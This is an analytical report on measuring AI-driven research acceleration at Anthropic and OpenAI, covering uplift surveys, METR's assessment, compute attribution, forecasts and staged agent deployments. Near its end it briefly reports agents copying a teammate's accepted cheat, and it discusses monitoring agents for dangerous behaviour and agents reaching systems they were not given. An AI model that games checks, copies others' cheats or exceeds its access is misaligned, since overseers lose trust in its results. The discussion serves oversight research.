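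Suppose an engineer uses Claude to finish two jobs in a five-day week. Without AI, the first would take seven days and the second, a cleanup that nobody urgently needs, would take 13. The engineer therefore did 20 days of work in five, which is four times as fast. But without AI, the engineer would have skipped the cleanup. If the cleanup has no value, the engineer did only seven days of useful work in five, which is 1.4 times as fast.

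Anthropic's question asked about projects people would have worked on regardless, probably to avoid counting low-value work. It may still have counted some, because people can do plenty of low-value work within a worthwhile project.

Greenblatt also objects that Anthropic's claims were inconsistent. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an uplift of around 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. By Greenblatt's rule, making everyone about 5.3 times as fast would be enough. Either Anthropic had a very different model of research, or its survey measured something much weaker than speed.

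His own guess was that AI made Anthropic's staff as productive as if they worked 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times as fast for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in these numbers, but thought well-informed employees would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he had believed the fourfold speedup, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3 years.

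Greenblatt would prefer a survey, ideally run by a third party, of employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting. He cares more about informed answers than a representative sample. Surveying these employees would reduce confusion about the question, but they may also share assumptions about how fast AI is progressing.

In June Anthropic accepted part of the criticism. It said the true uplift in March was probably somewhat lower than the poll suggested, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still thought it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

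### A survey designed to rule something out

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher, and therefore that the risk from automated research was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. The result would therefore have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

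Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no.

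METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people who gave worrying answers, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with those people makes the final result look more reassuring, even if every conversation is fair. Some people who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, and Anthropic didn't ask them to reconsider.

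The survey's wording could also have influenced people's answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether Anthropic's stricter ASL-4 safety level applied to AI research. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended more neutral wording, more participants, and either an option for "very unlikely", such as below 1%, or a box where people could enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to say how long each participant had used the model.

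METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating an important field of research.

The two surveys could easily be wrong in opposite directions. An employee who is enthusiastic about a new model might exaggerate how much it helps, but play down its abilities in a survey about whether stricter safety rules should apply. The surveys also measured different things, since an AI that makes a researcher much more productive may still be unable to do the researcher's job alone.

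### From one person's day to the whole lab

| Figure | Whom or what it describes |
|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI's whole research organisation |
| 6 interactive agent hours per employee hour | Anthropic's workforce |
| 30,000 agents at once | Anthropic's main internal platform |
| 26% of work led by Claude | All the AI research and development that Anthropic measured |
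| $600 of inference a day | The median OpenAI researcher |
| Experiments per active experimenter | One person's work, on average |
| 8 and 45 times as much code | One Anthropic engineer's work, on average |
| 4 times the output | One employee's estimate of their own work |
| 76% success on open-ended problems | Single sessions with Claude |

The first four rows count a group's time, agents and tasks, not the research it produces. Adding up individual gains isn't enough to work out the lab's gain, because people share computing power and depend on each other's time.

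Suppose each of a lab's 100 researchers can now prepare eight times as many experiments as before, but the lab has only enough chips to run twice as many. Every researcher can truthfully report an eightfold gain in preparing experiments. The lab may learn more than twice as much as before if the researchers use the extra options to choose better experiments to run, but otherwise most of their extra work is wasted.

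People's attention is also in short supply. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, which takes up some of the time the agents save. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

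AI can do some of the checking. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Other systems search the agents' records for dangerous behaviour. According to IT之家, they flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, with the 50 or so highest-priority ones going to a person and the rest checked automatically.

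To measure the whole group's output, a lab would need to record what the research achieved, such as how many improvements went into its main training runs each quarter and how much computing power each improvement saved. METR similarly suggested that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency over time. Neither lab included such a measure in its September figures.

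## Outside assessments of how much AI speeds up a lab

The labs' September figures were counts of agents, tasks and lines of code. But labs do research to get better models, so a speedup in research can also be measured by how fast the models improve. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators measure this with its internal data. Other researchers have since questioned the evaluators' answer or worked out their own from published numbers.

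### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators interviewed around fifteen people at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes measurements from pretraining (a model's initial training on huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards successful attempts), the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of a future model's scores. METR also saw figures on headcount, staff surveys and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*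 that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The public sees much less than METR did, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. So METR saw estimates of the kind of progress that Anthropic's September figures left out, but nobody else can check them.

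Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

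METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It is unclear which way this pressure would push the main estimate, since a fast pace may please investors but alarm regulators.

### Twice as fast on a benchmark index

METR needed a measure that works for models from both early 2024 and late 2026, which no single benchmark does. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. When models of middling ability take both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how scores on the two tests relate, so the index can place a weak model and a strong one on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

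Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
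| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Changing the method widens the range, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, in the documentation for a Claude Haiku model, was about 1.7, and that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised it to 1.9. From the public models alone, you could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

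METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the Anthropic-only figure is probably the better estimate for Anthropic.

The historical rate could also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, because the best models get most of the questions right, leaving few that can distinguish between them.

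Even a perfect index would cover only well-specified tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, and METR considers the link between these scores and broader real-world ability uncertain. A model can get much better at answering hard questions without improving equally at choosing experiments.

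### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate. AI would account for about 0.7 and everything else for about 0.2.

Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's grounds for the guess, so outsiders can follow only part of the reasoning. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.) The published findings mainly narrow down the other possible causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably did matter when the pace picked up in late 2025, so the 80% figure applies to the acceleration still under way in October 2026, not the whole year. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain.

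METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. If that is right, most of the speedup presumably comes from researchers working with agents. Researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make such contributions on its own. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

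### Had the July models already crossed the line?

On the same day, METR published a companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR had a private version of the report and the data from the larger assessment. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of progress to which AI contributes substantially.

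The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give early warning. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it declared the doubling on 10 November. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the declaration came almost four months late, enough time at double the old pace for almost eight months' worth of progress. Cotra read METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

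METR's earlier review shows how much an evaluator's access can matter. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report. METR also had results from its own tests, whereas readers of the November assessment have only the evidence the assessment provides.

### Does some of the credit belong to chips?

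Tadepalli (2026) gives the most detailed challenge to the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the pace, but argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that these chips account for some of the acceleration.

METR ruled out training compute as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but experiment compute is a separate budget and could have grown faster while training compute stayed on its old trend. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that METR's only other statement about experiment compute was that it saw no significant bottleneck there over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, but thinks this is because Anthropic can buy or reassign more chips.

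The calculation uses Greenblatt's rule, in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. If AI makes the staff twice as productive and the lab changes nothing else, research goes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. An extra chip also adds 1.46 times as much research as before, because the researchers have more good uses for it. If chips cost the same as before, the lab should keep buying them until an extra chip adds no more research than it did at the start, which happens when experiment compute has also doubled. That speeds research up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, so research goes 1.46 × 1.37 = 2 times as fast overall.

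Because the two effects multiply, each one's share of the gain depends on its exponent. Labour, where AI helps, accounts for 55% and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. The remaining 20% still goes to METR's other causes, which Tadepalli concedes is messy.

The result depends on how far compute really followed labour. The table continues the example of a staff twice as productive.

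| Experiment compute | Pace of research | AI's share of this gain | AI's share of Anthropic's whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.46 times | 100% | 80% |
| 1.24 times | 1.61 times | 80% | 64% |
| 2 times | 2 times | 55% | 44% |

A lab might stop at the middle row if chips became more expensive as it bought more. Anthropic has to take extra chips from training or paying customers, or buy them in a tight market. Tadepalli admits that the assumption of a constant cost is probably false. But Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the gain it shares with compute only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold each time the lab doubled its experiment compute. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's rule implies, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples with each doubling.

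Anthropic could also have been slow to react. In the middle row, it has made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because the company presumably argues every month about how to allocate its chips.

The 80% would be easier to defend if labour mattered far more than Greenblatt assumes, with an exponent of around 0.9. But Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, the exponent on labour should be below 0.55.

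METR's interviews give the argument some support. According to Barlark, one researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another described being held up only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. These researchers would use more chips if they had them, but the interviews don't show that they got more.

Growth in experiment compute can explain an acceleration only if it was faster after October 2025 than before, because the old pace of progress already included a rapidly growing supply of chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If spending grew at a steady fourfold a year, it can't explain why progress sped up. The total also includes training and serving customers, so it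 doesn't show how fast experiment compute grew, which Anthropic knows but the public doesn't.

Part of the disagreement may be about whether to count the effect of the extra chips as AI's contribution. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it, since the chips became worth buying only because AI could make use of them. This is reasonable for estimating how fast Anthropic would be advancing if useful AI had never existed. But a progress multiplier holds other resources fixed, so it should exclude the extra chips.

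The distinction also matters for efforts to slow AI progress. If the extra chips account for 36% of the acceleration, limiting labs' research compute would have a larger effect than METR's 80% suggests. Tadepalli thinks this strengthens the case for the AI Futures Project's proposed caps on research compute. The distinction matters less for Anthropic's threshold, because 44% of the acceleration could still count as a substantial part.

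### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Cotra estimated that AI has to make researchers four to nine times as fast to double the pace of progress. She thinks the figure must now be higher, perhaps around ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from internal models.

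Those numbers work backwards from the models or rely on what people say about themselves. In July Kwa had worked forwards from a single published figure, Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per person as before AI. Suppose research has two ingredients, code and everything else (thinking, reading, running experiments, talking to colleagues), and that each took half of a researcher's time before AI. In the simplest economic model:

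researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

This gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The exponent is there because more code is less useful when nothing else increases with it.

Kwa tested whether the answer depends on how easily code can replace the rest of the work. It barely does, because the eightfold increase has already happened and each kind of researcher would have reached it in a different way. In the models of whole labs, by contrast, the elasticity between labour and compute matters a great deal.

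The middle columns below show how. In the first row, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers spend most of their time elsewhere. AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code in the little time left. In the last row, researchers code nearly all day, so AI needs to have made coding only about five times as fast. The two speedups are worth about the same because additional code has little value in the first case and a lot in the last.

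| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup | Time now spent coding | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

Kwa describes this as a mathematical coincidence. Elasticity has almost no effect on the uplift when code output has risen by a factor near e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's factor of eight is close to that.

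The last column applies Kwa's equations to Anthropic's later figure for the third quarter, 45 times the code. Here the coincidence disappears, and the uplift could be anything from below four to above 12. That range includes Cotra's ten and the staff's 12, but also figures much too low for a doubling. By autumn, you could no longer infer much about uplift from the amount of code unless you also knew how researchers spent their time.

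How staff spend their time is useful evidence for the earlier figure too. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff are unlikely to spend less than 17% of their day coding, which would rule out elasticities below 0.5. The figure depends more on the guess that coding once took half of their time. If it took 30%, the uplift from eight times the code would be 1.9, and if it took 70%, the uplift would be 4.3. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

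### Why 2.8 times is not a doubling

By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55) if compute doesn't change. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, which Kwa says basically requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding. Anthropic could therefore say in April that AI's effect was well short of doubling its progress, even if its researchers were producing more than twice as much.

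The figure of 3.5 applies only to research on algorithms. Greenblatt's figure of about 5.3 is a better guide to Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the progress of its models. By the same calculation, an uplift of 2.8 would have made the models improve only about 1.5 times as fast.

Kwa isn't reassured by this. If experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift rose to 3.5, research would go about five times as fast (2 × 2.5), though AI by itself would only just have doubled the speed. Kwa made this point months before Tadepalli, and it rests on the same rule that a lab can get much faster before AI's separate contribution looks dramatic.

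### Wordy code and code that nobody needed

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. A METR trial from early 2025 randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Ten developers in the trial wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is that much wordier, eight times the lines contain only 4.4 times the substance, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1.

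Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about half of the increase in code per person at Anthropic. The amount was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times the old level, even though newer models aren't much wordier than the ones before them.

Some code does something new that nobody needed. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and code that redoes an entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. AI may speed up writing such code by more than 20 times, but Kwa supposes it is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. If half of Anthropic's code is worth a tenth of the usual amount, eight times the code is again worth only 4.4 times as much, for an uplift of 2.1. With both problems together, the uplift falls to about 1.55, which is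 also what Greenblatt guessed for Redwood Research in April.

AI may also speed up routine code much more than important code. Kwa modelled this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds, and got an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7. Accounting for the code's wordiness as well lowered the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

The formula assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but researchers may also write code because it has become fun. The developers METR studied in 2025 misjudged AI's effect on their work, thinking it had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A reader of Kwa's note described a different problem in product development, where the reader's team could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Measuring that team's progress by the amount of code it wrote would show a large gain.

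The true figure could also be higher. If AI made the rest of the work just 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding alone. That seems reasonable given the evidence available in July, but the eightfold increase doesn't support a very precise estimate.

Timing people on the same job is a better approach than counting code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

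Writing more code could not inflate this result, because only the script's running time counted. But the result compares two models rather than a model with no AI, so the full uplift is larger if Opus 4.6 was already helping. It also comes from a single task with a clear score, and in Anthropic's own experiments agents did far better on such tasks than when their methods had to work in a new setting.

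### How the forecasts moved

In mid-August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's assessment led them to change their minds.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and none of the others expected one sooner. On 10 November, they all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top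 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason they revised their forecasts.

They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date:

| Method | When the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
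| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic published | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can drive the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them draw on evidence from one company. An error in Anthropic's data or in METR's interpretation would shift several of the dates at once. Extrapolating a trend also assumes that nothing will slow it, but several of the methods leave out the further speedup from better AI, so their dates could be too late.

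The February date needs particular caution. To get it, the forecasters ran their model many times with different settings and discarded the runs that didn't fit METR's estimate. The model had put the probability of what then happened at under 4%, so the surviving runs may be the right ones, or the model may have left something out. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May. They have several ideas about why the model was wrong, but they describe their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and said that some of the modelling might contain errors.

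Mowshowitz did not find the news so surprising. He pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and he changed his already short forecast only slightly. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Tadepalli's reply came 18 days after the new forecasts. If AI directly causes only 44% of the acceleration, it has made progress around 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast, close to the top of Greenblatt's range, instead of 1.7 times. The February date would then lose most of its support, because the forecasters chose their runs to match 1.7. The straight-line forecast would be less affected because it extends the total pace of progress, whatever the cause. It could still be right if Anthropic can keep adding chips for experiments as fast as it has in the past year.

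## Ways to judge a large deployment before it starts

METR measured Anthropic's acceleration after it had begun. A lab that plans to start 10,000 agents next month has less evidence, because nobody has seen those agents work together. It can test one copy, list the work that people still do, or calculate how many copies its chips will run. These methods take fairly few resources but don't measure cooperation. The lab can also try a small team or expand in steps, which tests cooperation only among as many agents as it has run so far.

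### Testing one copy

METR's time horizon is the best-known test of a single agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a long task must be one coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a lab could give each problem to a different copy. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that you can understand only if you know what you have already tried. The time horizon is therefore most useful for judging the parts of a project that extra copies can't divide among themselves.

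It is less useful for predicting what happens when many copies attempt the same task. METR gives each agent six attempts at each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has no chance on the tasks it always failed, a thousand copies won't solve them either. But if it has a 10% chance on one of them, it will still fail all six attempts 53% of the time, while a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly include a success.

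Six attempts are too few to distinguish between these cases. A lab could learn more by giving the agent 300 attempts at a few of the tasks it failed. If the true success rate were 1%, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Rare failures also matter more in a large deployment. If 10,000 agents each do one job and 1% of them fail, there are 100 failures to deal with. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

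### Why these tests are getting harder to use

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year ago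 were clearly below it. Both findings about evaluation design can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without its researchers finding it useful.

These tasks draw more on research taste than fixing bugs does, but people have to grade the answers, so collecting enough results for a trend is expensive. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

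The older kind of measurement also depends increasingly on how you analyse it. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that the horizons' doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less certain. METR estimates how long each task takes people, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

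Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's length relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that were two to 30 minutes long, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

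A more basic problem is that a lab's agents won't work on METR's tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on jobs from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. By that ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours could handle jobs of only about an hour from OpenAI's staff.

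People disagree about what causes the gap. One likely cause is that METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while an employee's request may have neither. The tasks also don't require cooperation, as METR pointed out in January, while most human projects that last months do. So a better score for one copy shows that the copies can do harder pieces of a project, but not that they can divide the project up and combine the results.

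### Listing the work that people still do

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes the task inventory that Anthropic and OpenAI both used for their September figures. The inventory is modeled on O\*NET, an American database of about 1,000 occupations. O\*NET's own tasks are too broad for this purpose. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's list has over sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI split a task whenever it expected AI to take over the parts at very different times.

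Before a large deployment, a list of which steps agents can do and which still need people can show where work will pile up. If agents can write and run experiments but people still decide which results are worth a bigger test, 10,000 agents will create a long queue for those people.

The length of the queue depends on how much time the leftover tasks take, not just on how many there are. Suppose AI can do all but six of the sixty tasks, and the lab can run it fast enough that its share of the work takes almost no time. By Amdahl's law, research could go up to 100 times as fast if those six tasks used to take 1% of the staff's time, but only up to 2.5 times as fast if they took 40%. A lab that wants to use the inventory for a forecast therefore also has to measure hours, preferably before the agents change how everybody works.

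Epoch AI calls its ratings of how far AI has automated each task "quite subjective", and its list of tasks could become obsolete. A human researcher may need to write a memo for colleagues, but agents could share their results another way, so a task that AI does badly might not slow them down. A deployment also creates work that wasn't on the list, such as reading the logs of thousands of agents.

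### Forecasting how many copies will fit

Labs usually know about new chips well before the chips arrive. Suppose a lab has 50,000 chips, expects another 150,000 in June, and reserves 10% of them for research agents. By the earlier estimate for long jobs, each chip can run about four copies. The lab could run 20,000 copies now and 80,000 in June. If it then raised the agents' share to 30%, it could run 240,000 without buying more chips.

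A capacity forecast estimates the maximum number of copies that could run, months in advance. Outsiders can make a rough forecast from public information about a company's chips. The estimate will be wrong if the next model needs more computing power for each job, or if better software lets each chip run more copies. The forecast also doesn't cover whether there will be enough useful work for, say, 80,000 copies.

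### Two forecasts from the same pilot

A trial with a small team is the most direct way to learn how well copies work together, but its results can be surprisingly uninformative about a large deployment. The following numbers are invented. A lab tries teams of up to 64 agents on its own research and measures their output as a multiple of what one agent produces. Two formulas fit the results:

power curve: output = n^0.25

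logarithmic curve: output = 1 + 0.44 × ln(n)

Here n is the number of agents and ln is the natural logarithm. On the power curve, each doubling of the team raises output by 19%. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling adds about 0.3, however large the team already is.

| Agents | Power curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
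| 256 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 5.1 |

The curves never differ by more than about 15% within the pilot and agree almost exactly at 64 agents, but at 10,000 agents one is twice as high as the other. On the logarithmic curve, the lab would need about 760 million agents to reach an output of ten. If the deployment is worth its cost only when output rises at least sevenfold, the lab can't tell from the pilot whether to go ahead, or whether the deployment would exceed a safety threshold set at eight times the output of one agent.

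Repeating the pilot would help a little. If results varied by about 30% from run to run, and the lab already knew one agent's output precisely, it would need around 75 runs with 16 agents each to tell the curves apart reliably. With 1,024 agents per run, it would need only eight runs but more agents in total.

But the smaller runs are enough only if one of these two curves is right. Output might instead follow the power curve up to 500 agents and then stop rising because all the work has to pass through one overloaded reviewer. Ten thousand agents would then produce 4.7 times as much as one, and no pilot with fewer than 500 would show the plateau.

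Uncertainty about how output grows with the number of copies can matter more than uncertainty about capacity. Going from 80,000 to 240,000 copies would raise output by 32% on the power curve but only 8% on the logarithmic curve, so the lab might gain more from finding out which curve applies than from ordering chips.

A pilot is more informative if it reproduces the shortages that the full deployment will face. If 10,000 agents will share 100 human reviewers and 20,000 chips for experiments, a fair pilot with 64 agents would have about five hours a day of one reviewer's time and 128 chips. If the lab instead gives the pilot a full-time team of reviewers and 2,000 chips, the agents will never have to wait, and the results will look too good. The pilot should also use the lab's own work, because in the controlled experiments a group could do much better than one agent on one benchmark and much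 worse on another.

### Expanding in steps

The lab could go from 64 agents to 10,000 in stages, stopping at 256, 1,024 and 4,096. Before each stage, it would write down what each curve predicts. The predictions differ by only 16% at 256 agents but by 40% at 1,024, which is still only about a tenth of the planned deployment.

A stopping rule works best if the lab sets it before the results arrive, when nobody has an interest in explaining them away. The lab might decide not to expand further if output exceeds both predictions by 20%, which would mean the lab doesn't understand how the agents are working. It might also stop if any agent gets into a system that nobody gave it access to.

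Small stages can't rule out rare incidents. If 64 agents work for ten days without an incident, the lab has 640 clean agent-days. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is then about one every 213 agent-days, and at that rate 10,000 agents would have about 47 incidents a day. Ten clean days with 256 agents would bring the total to 3,200 agent-days. At the new upper bound, the next stage of 1,024 agents would have about one incident a day.

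This calculation assumes that an agent in a large group misbehaves as often as an agent in a small one. Vaid's experiments give good reason to doubt that, because agents that rarely cheated alone usually copied a teammate's cheat once it had been accepted. Each stage therefore needs its own monitoring and has to last long enough for problems to appear. If a faulty research result typically takes six weeks to be discovered, a two-week stage with no known problems shows very little about the quality of the agents' research.

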